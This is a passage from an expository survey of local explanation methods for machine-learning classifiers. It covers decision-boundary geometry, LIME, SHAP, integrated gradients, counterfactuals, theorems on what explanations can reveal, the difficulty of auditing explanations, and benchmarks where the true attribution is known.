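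A more direct approach is to search for the nearest boundary point by numerical optimization. For the small networks in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), this took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. The search can return a point that isn't the nearest. Wang and colleagues note that finding the nearest point exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

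### How large the errors are in trained models

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compared the linear estimate with distances from such a search. The network had 12 hidden layers and distinguished ships from planes in small photographs, each summarized by 200 numbers. The linear estimate was too short by a factor of about two for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away.

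Most of the error was in the length of the step. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary kept the gradient's direction but searched along it for the actual crossing, the distance averaged 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. But a nearly correct distance doesn't imply a nearly correct direction. If the boundary is flat, a path that is 6 percent too long is 19 degrees off course. The measured angles tended to grow with distance from the boundary, and for 7 percent of the images the path left the range of valid images before it crossed. Searching along the gradient therefore gave a good estimate of the distance to the boundary but was less reliable for identifying which features to change. This evidence comes from a single small network with smooth units instead of ReLUs.

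The linear step can stop short of the boundary or overshoot it, depending on how the score curves along the way. Suppose a rejected applicant has a score of −1 that initially rises by 1 per unit of distance along the gradient. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is then 1, regardless of how the slope changes further along.

| Score after moving a distance t | Score at t = 1 | Actual distance to the boundary |
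|---|---|---|
| −1 + t + 0.2t² | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| −1 + t | 0 | 1 |
| −1 + t − 0.2t² | −0.2 | 1.38 |
| −1 + t − 0.3t² | −0.3 | never reached |

All four have the same score and gradient at the input, so no formula that uses only those two can tell them apart.

Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, tested this account on 80 shallow models. The share of rejected people for whom the linear step ended on the favourable side had a correlation of 0.985 with the share for whom the score curved upwards. The step reached the boundary for 73.6 percent of rejected people in data about defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and for all rejected people in German credit records. Training the COMPAS model with a penalty on its gradient cut the average error from 0.070 to 0.014, but the success rate fell to 32 percent because the step more often ended just short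 of the boundary.

The estimate also depends on which version of the score a person uses. The lender's applicant has a log-odds score of 4 and a coefficient vector of length 5, which gives the correct distance of 0.8, or $8,000. Applying the formula to the probability minus 0.5 instead means dividing 0.482 by a gradient of length 0.088, which gives 5.46, or $54,600, even though the classifier and its boundary are the same. On three data sets, Yueksel could move the step's success rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent by rescaling the score in ways that changed no decision.

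Researchers disagree about how curved the boundaries of trained networks are. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that straight lines between boundary points often strayed from the boundary, and concluded that it was far from flat. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) cites experiments in which boundaries close to the data were flat in almost all directions. Both findings can be true, because a boundary in hundreds of dimensions can be flat in most directions and bend sharply in a few. Lines between boundary points that belong to different images also cover much longer distances than experiments close to the data.

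### Surrogates fitted around the boundary

LIME centres its surrogate on the input, where there may be few or no examples of the other class. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) proposes centring it on the boundary instead. The method draws samples in a growing sphere around the input until one falls in the other class. It then draws new samples evenly from a sphere around that point, labels them with the classifier and fits a linear model.

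Laugel and colleagues first used a two-feature data set in which the classes form interlocking half-moons. LIME's flat boundaries had similar slopes for inputs in different places, so they followed the overall trend and missed the local boundary. The researchers then trained random forests on four real data sets and measured how well each surrogate separated the two classes the forest predicted, within a radius around the input of 5 percent of the distance to the farthest example. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

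| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Surrogate centred on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel helped little, which supports the view that where the samples are drawn matters as well as how widely they are spread. But the test measures only whether the linear model and the classifier predict the same class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbourhood can be too small to contain any boundary.

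A surrogate centred on the boundary also describes the classifier's behaviour there rather than at the input. For the two-unit network at (0.8, 1), samples within 0.27 of the nearest boundary point would give coefficients proportional to (−1, 5), while the local weights at the input are (2, 2). The two coefficients of x₁ have opposite signs, but each is correct for its location.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* still samples around the input but fits a surrogate that can bend. Its method, HF-LIME, adds up terms such as max(x₁ − 2, 0), so that a feature can have different slopes above and below a threshold. The experiments covered five data sets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, and measured each surrogate's error in predicted probability on 50,000 fresh samples. HF-LIME's average error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than that of LEMON, which samples the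 same way as HF-LIME but fits an ordinary linear model. LEMON did slightly better in a few settings.

LEMON's error was already 47 percent below LIME's, so much of the improvement came from better sampling and did not require a bent surrogate. The paper presents HF-LIME as a way to capture the local boundary, but its experiments measured errors in probability around the input, not errors in the boundary's position. The bent surrogate is also harder to interpret, because a feature no longer has a single coefficient.

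### Gradients at the boundary

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearest boundary, and they propose taking the gradient there instead of at the input. In the two-unit network, this gives (−1, 5) for both (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The gradient at the input is a good substitute if the gradient changes slowly. If it changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradients at the input and at the boundary differ by at most λ times the distance between them.

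A single boundary point may not represent all the segments near an input, so Wang and colleagues also tried integrated gradients with the nearest boundary point as the baseline. At (0.8, 1), this method assigns 0.004 to x₁ and 2.096 to x₂, which add up to the full score of 2.1 because the score at the baseline is zero.

They compared the methods on 1,500 photographs of objects with known positions, using several search methods to approximate the nearest points on the decision boundary. One measure was the share of the attribution that fell inside a box drawn around the object.

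| Method | Standard network | Network trained to resist small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Moving the gradient to the boundary made no difference by this measure, but moving the baseline of integrated gradients to the boundary did. On the standard network, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image did just as well, at 0.55. The box is also a weak test of faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes are too large or miss relevant objects.

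The gradients at the input and at the boundary differed by 8.48 on average in the standard network, but by 0.41 in the network trained to resist small changes. That fits the bound above, though the difference would also shrink if the second network's gradients were simply shorter.

### Counterfactuals and coefficients

A counterfactual explanation takes an input and gives another that the classifier would put in a different class. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls the explanation strong if no such input is closer to the original, and weak otherwise. Practical search methods may return only weak ones.

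In a linear model, the strong counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient, provided that distance means straight-line distance. Other measures of distance give other answers for the same model. With the lender's coefficients of 3 for income and −4 for debt, the applicant would reach the boundary through these changes:

| What the search minimizes | Change in income | Change in debt |
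|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | −$4,800 | +$6,400 |
| Sum of the changes | none | +$10,000 |
| Largest single change | −$5,714 | +$5,714 |

If only one feature may change, the required change is the score divided by the feature's coefficient, so a larger coefficient means a smaller change. For the applicant, the required change is a $13,333 fall in income or a $10,000 rise in debt. A large change in a counterfactual can therefore mean that the feature is important or unimportant, depending on how many features were allowed to change.

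In a curved model, the sign of a local weight can even suggest the wrong direction for moving a feature to reach the boundary. At (0.8, 1), the two-unit network's local weights are both 2, which implies that lowering either feature by 1.05 would reach the boundary. Lowering x₂ by 0.54 is enough to reach it, but lowering x₁ never does, and x₁ has to be raised by 2.7 instead.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) used this comparison to test surrogates in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. They searched for the smallest change in each feature that flipped the prediction, then calculated the change that a surrogate implied. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two changes differed by less than 0.25 on the rescaled features. CLEAR, their own method, balances the samples between classes, makes the surrogate match the model's prediction at the input, and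 lets the surrogate include squares and products of features.

| Data | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris flowers | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 57 | 77 |
| Credit default | 12 | 39 | 55 |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 54 | 81 |

The last column makes the method look better than it is, because the added boundary points are the same ones used in the test. CLEAR's lead over LIME also has several possible causes, including its more flexible formula. LIME's low results are still informative. On the credit data, its surrogates accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the model's outputs and gave the right class more than 94 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the implied changes were close. Small errors in probability can produce large errors in the boundary's position. If the probability rises by 0.1 per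 unit of a feature, an error of 0.08 moves the implied crossing by 0.8 units.

White and d'Avila Garcez also argue that a counterfactual by itself is an incomplete explanation. It shows one change that would be enough to change the classification, but not how much each feature contributed to the current score or how the features interact.

### Complicated boundaries and unstable explanations

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. If the boundary near them is jagged, the gradient may rank cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. The paper estimates the uncertainty of explanations by measuring the distance between nearby boundary points along the boundary. This distance equals the straight-line distance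 on a flat boundary and is longer on a winding one. The longer it is, the less one input's explanation counts as evidence about its neighbour's, and the higher the uncertainty.

Hill and colleagues tested their uncertainty estimate by simplifying the classifiers. On German credit records, penalizing the number of leaves in a set of decision trees reduced the average uncertainty from 2.665 to 0.250. An existing measure of Kernel SHAP's sampling error fell only from 0.019 to 0.018. Repeated runs can therefore agree closely on an explanation that would not hold for a similar input. But they designed the estimate to fall as the decision boundary gets simpler, so this result confirms that it works as intended and doesn't show that the high-uncertainty explanations were wrong.

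Günther and colleagues cite this work in support of a broader conjecture that a classifier can have useful local explanations everywhere only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of it. However, a simple boundary does not guarantee stable gradients. The two-unit network's boundary has a single bend, and the inputs (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) are both closest to the same flat segment. The gradients at these inputs still differ because an edge between linear regions separates them.

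## Theorems on what a local linear explanation can reveal

A local linear explanation describes a model at one input or over one set of samples, but people use it to predict what the model would do elsewhere, for example if an applicant's income rose. Several theorems establish when such predictions are justified. Most require knowing something about the model besides the explanation, such as how quickly its gradient can change.

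### The curvature bound

Suppose the gradient of a score f changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L limits the curvature. At distance s from the input x₀, the slope along a straight path then differs from the tangent model's slope by at most Ls. Adding up these differences over a path of length r gives

|f(x) − t(x)| ≤ (L/2)·r²,

where t is the tangent model and r is the distance from x₀ to x.

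If the gradient has length 1 and L is 4, a step of 0.1 changes the tangent model's score by at most 0.1, and the prediction is off by at most 0.02. For a step of 1, the error can be as large as 2, which is more than the predicted change. The error is this large for both x + 2x² and x − 2x². Both functions have slope 1 at x = 0, so the tangent model predicts 1 at x = 1, but the true values are 3 and −1.

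The bound also guarantees that a step of length r along the gradient raises the score by at least r − 2r². This is positive for any r below 0.5, so the gradient correctly predicts the direction of the change for such steps. If the score at the input is 1, it stays above 1 − r − 2r² within a distance r, so the class cannot change within a distance of 0.5, half the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.

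In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L holds across two regions with different local weights. A cruder bound still applies. If the gradient along the path stays within D of the starting gradient, the tangent model's error is at most D times the distance.

Without a limit on how fast the gradient changes, the tangent model guarantees nothing about other inputs. For example, the function x − 0.001·sin(2000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −1. The tangent model at zero therefore predicts −1 at x = 1, where the true value is about 1. L is 4,000 for this function, so the bound correctly allows for huge errors.

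### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues turned this observation into a general test, which they revised in November 2026. It starts with the set of functions that a user considers possible, such as all differentiable functions. The prediction at x₀ rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. The next step is to draw some other inputs at random and determine which combinations of outputs the remaining functions can produce on them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it excludes a combination that the prediction alone allowed.

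An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but fails this test. The result also depends on what the user already knows. Gradients are informative if the user knows only that the function is linear, because the output and gradient at one input determine a linear function. They add nothing if the user already knows the coefficients.

For the set of all differentiable functions, gradients are never informative. The proof starts with any differentiable function g that has the right output at x₀, and any finite list of other inputs. A small enough ball around x₀ contains none of these inputs. We can smoothly change g inside the ball so that it has the reported gradient at x₀ and the same output there as before. The new function matches the explanation and has the same outputs as g on the whole list, so the gradient doesn't rule out any set of outputs for those inputs.

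Limiting both the length of the gradient and the curvature helps, but limiting the length alone doesn't, because a ripple like the one above can change the slope at x₀ while barely changing the function. With a gradient of length 1 and L = 4, the score must be higher than at x₀ at every point less than 0.5 away in the gradient's direction. If the gradient pointed the other way, the score at those points would have to be lower than at x₀. Random inputs can fall close to that path, where the gradient rules out some outputs.

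Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradients and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | All continuous functions | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
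| Nearest counterfactual | – | All continuous functions |

The nearest counterfactual does well because it guarantees that every closer input has the original class, whereas an ordinary counterfactual gives the class at only one other point. SHAP fails on deep trees even when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, where SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly. With continuous features, SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can have any outputs on them and still have the same SHAP values.

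For the uninformative cases in the table, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy each one by changing in a tiny area. Additional information about the model does help. If a gradient comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, it is informative even when the user otherwise knows only that the function's gradients are continuous and bounded.

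This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to exclude some outputs in a tiny neighbourhood. An explanation that fails excludes nothing with certainty. But the test treats all possible functions alike, so a user with good reason to think smooth functions are more likely than rippled ones may still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work.

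### Attributions that add up

A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour very close to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients also depend on a baseline that may be far away, which causes a different problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
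- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

Both SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. The table shows the results of applying such a method to three one-feature models, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
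|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| −4x up to 0.5, then 2x − 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but a small increase in the feature raises one output and lowers the other. The third has a negative attribution even though a small increase in the feature raises its output. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does near the input. The example extends to any number of features, because if a model ignores all but one, the ignored features get zero attribution and the remaining feature gets the whole difference.

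The theorem requires the set of possible models to be rich enough. For any behaviour that the user wants to detect within some interval around a feature's current value, such as a rising or falling output, the set must include models that behave this way inside the interval and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. The theorem also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the interval.

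Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any decision rule, the worst success rate on rising models and the worst success rate on falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. A rule that recognizes every rising model must therefore misclassify some falling model every time. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all. They cite researchers who took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

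The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. One of their families of models is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

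They also show that the plain gradient can answer these questions for small enough changes, where SHAP and integrated gradients may still fail. This is compatible with the negative result of Günther and colleagues, because how small the change must be depends on the model. A user who doesn't know a bound on the model's curvature can't tell whether a particular change is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to a 10-pixel watermark, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing those pixels by up to 5 percent changes the output by more than 1 percent. The test would detect such a change over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Even when the rate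 of change is limited in this way, the impossibility theorem still holds for complete and linear attributions.

When two features are correlated, like the two copies of the same debt in the lender's records, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. The proof has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

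### A guarantee for anchored explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove a positive result without assuming anything about the model's curvature. Their explanations use on/off features, coded as +1 and −1, and have at most k non-zero coefficients. Each explanation must also be anchored, meaning that its linear score w·x equals the model's output f(x) at the input being explained.

Such an explanation implies that the model's output is approximately f(x) for every input z with the same linear score as x. For example, explaining a bank's approval of a loan by the applicant's high income and low debt implies that the bank would usually approve other applicants who meet both conditions. The relevance error is the average error of this approximation over inputs with the same score as x. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that the model puts in a different class from x.

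Relevance error is hard to minimize directly. For ReLU networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, because an algorithm has to search over sets of features and, for each set, count over an enormous number of inputs. Fidelity error, the average error of the linear score over the whole neighbourhood, is much easier to estimate from samples. (Both errors are a quarter of the squared difference, with outputs scaled to run from −1 to 1.)

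The neighbourhood depends on a number σ, which controls how local the explanation is. Each feature keeps its current value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), independently of the others. About half the features change when σ is 0, 27 percent when it is 1, and 15 percent when it is 1.75. For every anchored explanation with at most k coefficients,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error.

The proof starts from the inputs that have the same linear score as x. Anchoring makes that score equal to f(x), so the relevance error is the fidelity error restricted to those inputs. If they make up a share P of the neighbourhood, they contribute P times the relevance error to the overall fidelity error, so the relevance error is at most the fidelity error divided by P. These inputs include every input that keeps the explanation's k features unchanged, so P is at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k.

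With five coefficients, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. At σ = 1, a fidelity error of 0.02 therefore guarantees a relevance error below 0.1. The guarantee gets weaker as the neighbourhood widens or the explanation gets longer.

This guarantee does not cover LIME's surrogates because they are not anchored, as in the earlier example of x₁x₂. When the linear score at the input is wrong, a good fit over the neighbourhood does not control the error of the claim about f(x).

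Koriche and colleagues compared the methods on neural networks trained on 16 data sets, explaining ten inputs from each with five coefficients, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. In all 160 cases, LIME's explanation did not match the model's output at the input being explained. In 7 of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes. The table gives average errors for four of the data sets. Its anchored explanations come from an exact solver with a time limit.

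| Data | Anchored: fidelity error | Anchored: relevance error | LIME: fidelity error | LIME: relevance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.007 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Postoperative patients | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.142 |
| Adult income | 0.152 | 0.094 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.047 |

LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the anchored explanations, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other. On the cancer data, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, more than the factor of 4.8 that the theorem allows for anchored explanations. The ratio for anchored explanations never exceeded 2. Larger samples didn't help LIME. On the four data sets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, anchored explanations from 100 samples had lower relevance errors than LIME's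 from 100,000. The errors varied a lot among the ten inputs from each data set, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction of the difference was consistent.

A low relevance error doesn't prove that the listed features matter. If a model gives every input the same output, every anchored explanation has a relevance error of zero, including one that lists a feature the model doesn't use. Such an explanation would have a high fidelity error, so users should check both errors.

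### Why explanations are hard to audit

Koriche and colleagues assume that whoever computes the explanation can run the model freely and reports the result honestly. A company that has to justify its decisions may have reasons to be dishonest, and earlier research shows that someone can build a classifier whose explanations look harmless even when its decisions are harmful. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that people receive.

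In this framework, each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region around the input where it is supposed to match the model. An auditor sees a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations, but can't run the model. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model too often within their regions.

To check an explanation, an auditor needs other inputs that fall inside its region, so smaller regions require more data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if the smallest region contains a share λ of the data, the auditor may need roughly 1/λ inputs. With fewer, there are always models and explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. If each region contains one in a million people, for example, the auditor may need data on roughly a million people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing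 method that needs a number of inputs proportional to 1/λ, so larger regions make auditing feasible.

For many kinds of data, the regions have to be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider inputs spread evenly over three nested spheres of nearly equal size, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere, with a ball as its region, is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. This maximum is about one input in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 69 trillion with 30. They designed the example to be difficult, but they expect explanations of image classifiers to be similarly local, because an explanation of one photograph rarely applies to another.

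SHAP is outside this framework because it doesn't specify a region or a local classifier. Passing the audit also isn't enough to establish trust, since an explanation can match the model's decisions in its region and still mislead in other ways. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify such explanations alone, and that an independent auditor needs more access to the model. For example, an auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can test as many points inside a region as they need.

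### Do the theorems apply to real models?

The negative theorems cover every function a model might compute, but training produces only some of these. The proof about gradients relies on functions that change abruptly in a tiny ball around the explained input, and nothing suggests that trained networks usually do this at the inputs people ask about. Researchers can also train networks to have low curvature or estimate the curvature of existing ones, including language models, although estimates at sampled points don't guarantee a bound on the curvature between those points.

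Bilodeau and colleagues tested this reply on networks trained on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They recorded how much the output varied and whether it tended to be higher above or below the feature's current value, then checked whether the attributions predicted these results. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

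Real models are therefore easier to explain than the worst case, at least for local methods on some tabular data. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the experiments support the theorem. But both the theorem and the experiments are about whether attributions reveal the effect of a small change, which SHAP and integrated gradients don't compute. As in the lender example, a SHAP value can be a correct comparison with the average applicant, but it is a mistake to read it as a slope.

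Another reply is that many users don't need a guarantee. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. When LIME gave weight to the word "Posting" in a classifier of religious newsgroups, for example, an engineer could delete the word, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction changed, so the explanation only had to suggest something worth testing. But a rejected loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model, so they may not notice a wrong explanation until they have acted on it.

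## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

For most neural networks, nobody can write down the correct explanation of an output, so researchers test explanation methods on cases where they control the model or the data. They may choose a model so simple that its formula shows how much each feature contributes to the score, which tests whether an explanation is right about the model. Or they may generate the data so that they know which features are related to the class. This usually tests whether an explanation is right about the data.

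### Logistic regression and naive Bayes

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues used classifiers whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. In logistic regression, each term is the coefficient times the feature's value. In naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, each term measures how much more common the feature's value is in one class than in the other. They took these terms as the true contributions and tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other examples and averages the change in output.

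They trained both classifiers on 20 tabular data sets and ranked the features of each test example by the size of their contributions. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Classifier | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

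Results varied widely between data sets. For logistic regression, Kernel SHAP's correlation ranged from 0.90 on banknote data to −0.30 on insurance data, and LIME's from 0.81 to 0.05. The model's log-odds are linear, so curvature can't explain the errors. Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a simple task is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex one, although a method that succeeds may still fail on harder tasks.

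But part of the gap comes from how they define a contribution. The product of a coefficient and a feature's value depends on where the feature's scale starts. If the lender recorded income as the amount above $20,000 and adjusted the intercept, every score would stay the same, but the applicant's income term would fall from 9 to 3, and debt, at −4, would become the larger contribution. The SHAP values, −6 and 4, would not change, because they measure distance from the average applicant.

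Rahnama and colleagues found that scaling every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, instead of standardizing it, cut LIME's average correlation for logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.15 but barely affected the classifiers' accuracy. They suggest that explanation methods rely on hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. The new scale also moves each feature's zero point, which changes the "true" contributions and may help explain the drop in correlation.

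Differences in definition don't explain all of Kernel SHAP's error. When all features are numerical and standardized, their averages are zero, so exact SHAP values equal the true contributions. Yet Kernel SHAP scored only 0.86 on the Pima Indians diabetes data and 0.24 on the Spambase email data, which have only numerical features. The rest of the error presumably comes from how Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values.

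Another possible mismatch is between log-odds and probabilities. LIME and SHAP usually explain a probability, but the terms of a logistic model add up only in log-odds. In log-odds, the applicant's SHAP value for income is 1.5 times the size of the value for debt. In probabilities, the two values are almost equal in size (−0.258 and 0.242) because the S-curve compresses large changes in the score. Comparing explanations of probabilities with log-odds terms would therefore show errors even for a perfect method. Rahnama and colleagues avoided this by having every method explain the log-odds.

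SHAP did much better in an example from *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, by Naylor, French and colleagues (2021). They trained a logistic regression on hospital notes to predict which patients would die in hospital, then listed the most influential words for one patient. SHAP's list differed from the true list by one word, while LIME's shared only two words with it.

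### Additive models with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, converted every explanation to the same definition of a feature's contribution before comparing them. They multiplied LIME's coefficients by the feature values and added back the average that SHAP subtracts. Their models, such as x₁ + log(x₁x₄), are sums of functions that each use one or more features. When a function combines two features, its formula doesn't divide its value between them, so Carmichael and Scheirer compared that value with the sum of the explanation's numbers for both features.

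The first experiment tested five explanation methods on 2,000 randomly generated models. The errors of all five grew as the models had more features, more interactions, or interactions among more features at once. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the larger models, which is the only reason its average error appeared to fall as features were added.

They then trained two types of model on real data, one that adds up smooth curves and one that adds up the outputs of small neural networks. The error in the table is the cosine distance between the true and reported contributions, which is 0 when the two lists are proportional and 1 when they are perpendicular.

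| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| MNIST digits | Networks | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's success follows largely from its definition. For a sum of functions that share no features, the SHAP values of the features in one function add up to that function's output minus its average. Once Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, exact SHAP values always sum to the function's output, which is the correct answer. The test also doesn't measure how a method divides credit within an interaction. If x₁x₂ contributes 1, a method passes whether it gives each feature ½ or gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

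Carmichael and Scheirer also asked whether the methods whose contributions summed most closely to the model's output had the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between this fidelity and accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the seven models, so high fidelity did not reliably indicate that the individual contributions were accurate.

### Networks trained on a known rule

An ordinary trained network has no formula that separates the contributions of its features, so Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, took the true contributions from the rule that generated the training data. Each of three rules used only five or six of 20 features. One was linear, one included terms such as sin(x₀) + x₁², and one relied mainly on products of features. The table gives average rank correlations with the true contributions.

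| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's score varies most across the training data. LIME did almost as well on the linear rule but much worse on the other rules.

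For the two nonlinear rules, Katakam defined the correct explanation as the rule's gradient times the input. LIME and SHAP measure the effects of larger changes to the input, so they would score below 1 even if they worked perfectly. The networks for these rules also fit every training label, including some that were randomly wrong, so they must have learned something besides the rule. An explanation that credits a feature irrelevant to the rule may therefore describe the network correctly. Katakam used only correctly classified test examples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

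*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the second problem by supplying both data and models whose formulas are known. It defines each true attribution relative to a stated baseline input.

### Data with planted suppressors

The gap between a model and its data matters most for suppressors, features that a model uses only to cancel noise. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. As in the simulation that first tested the covariance pattern, the class signal was in the two left corners and a disturbance was in the two upper corners. A good classifier therefore uses the upper right corner, which has no class signal, to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

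The classifiers were linear and almost always correct when the class signal was strongest. A pixel counted as important only if it was statistically related to the class. The main measure was the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen important pixel above an unimportant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The covariance pattern and three related methods came close to 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, and SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation scored between these two groups. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation even gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the class signal is free of the disturbance.

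Two of the successful methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, can also explain single images. Their maps for one image closely matched their maps for the whole data set and barely resembled the image. The maps located the class signal well in general, but contained little information about the particular input.

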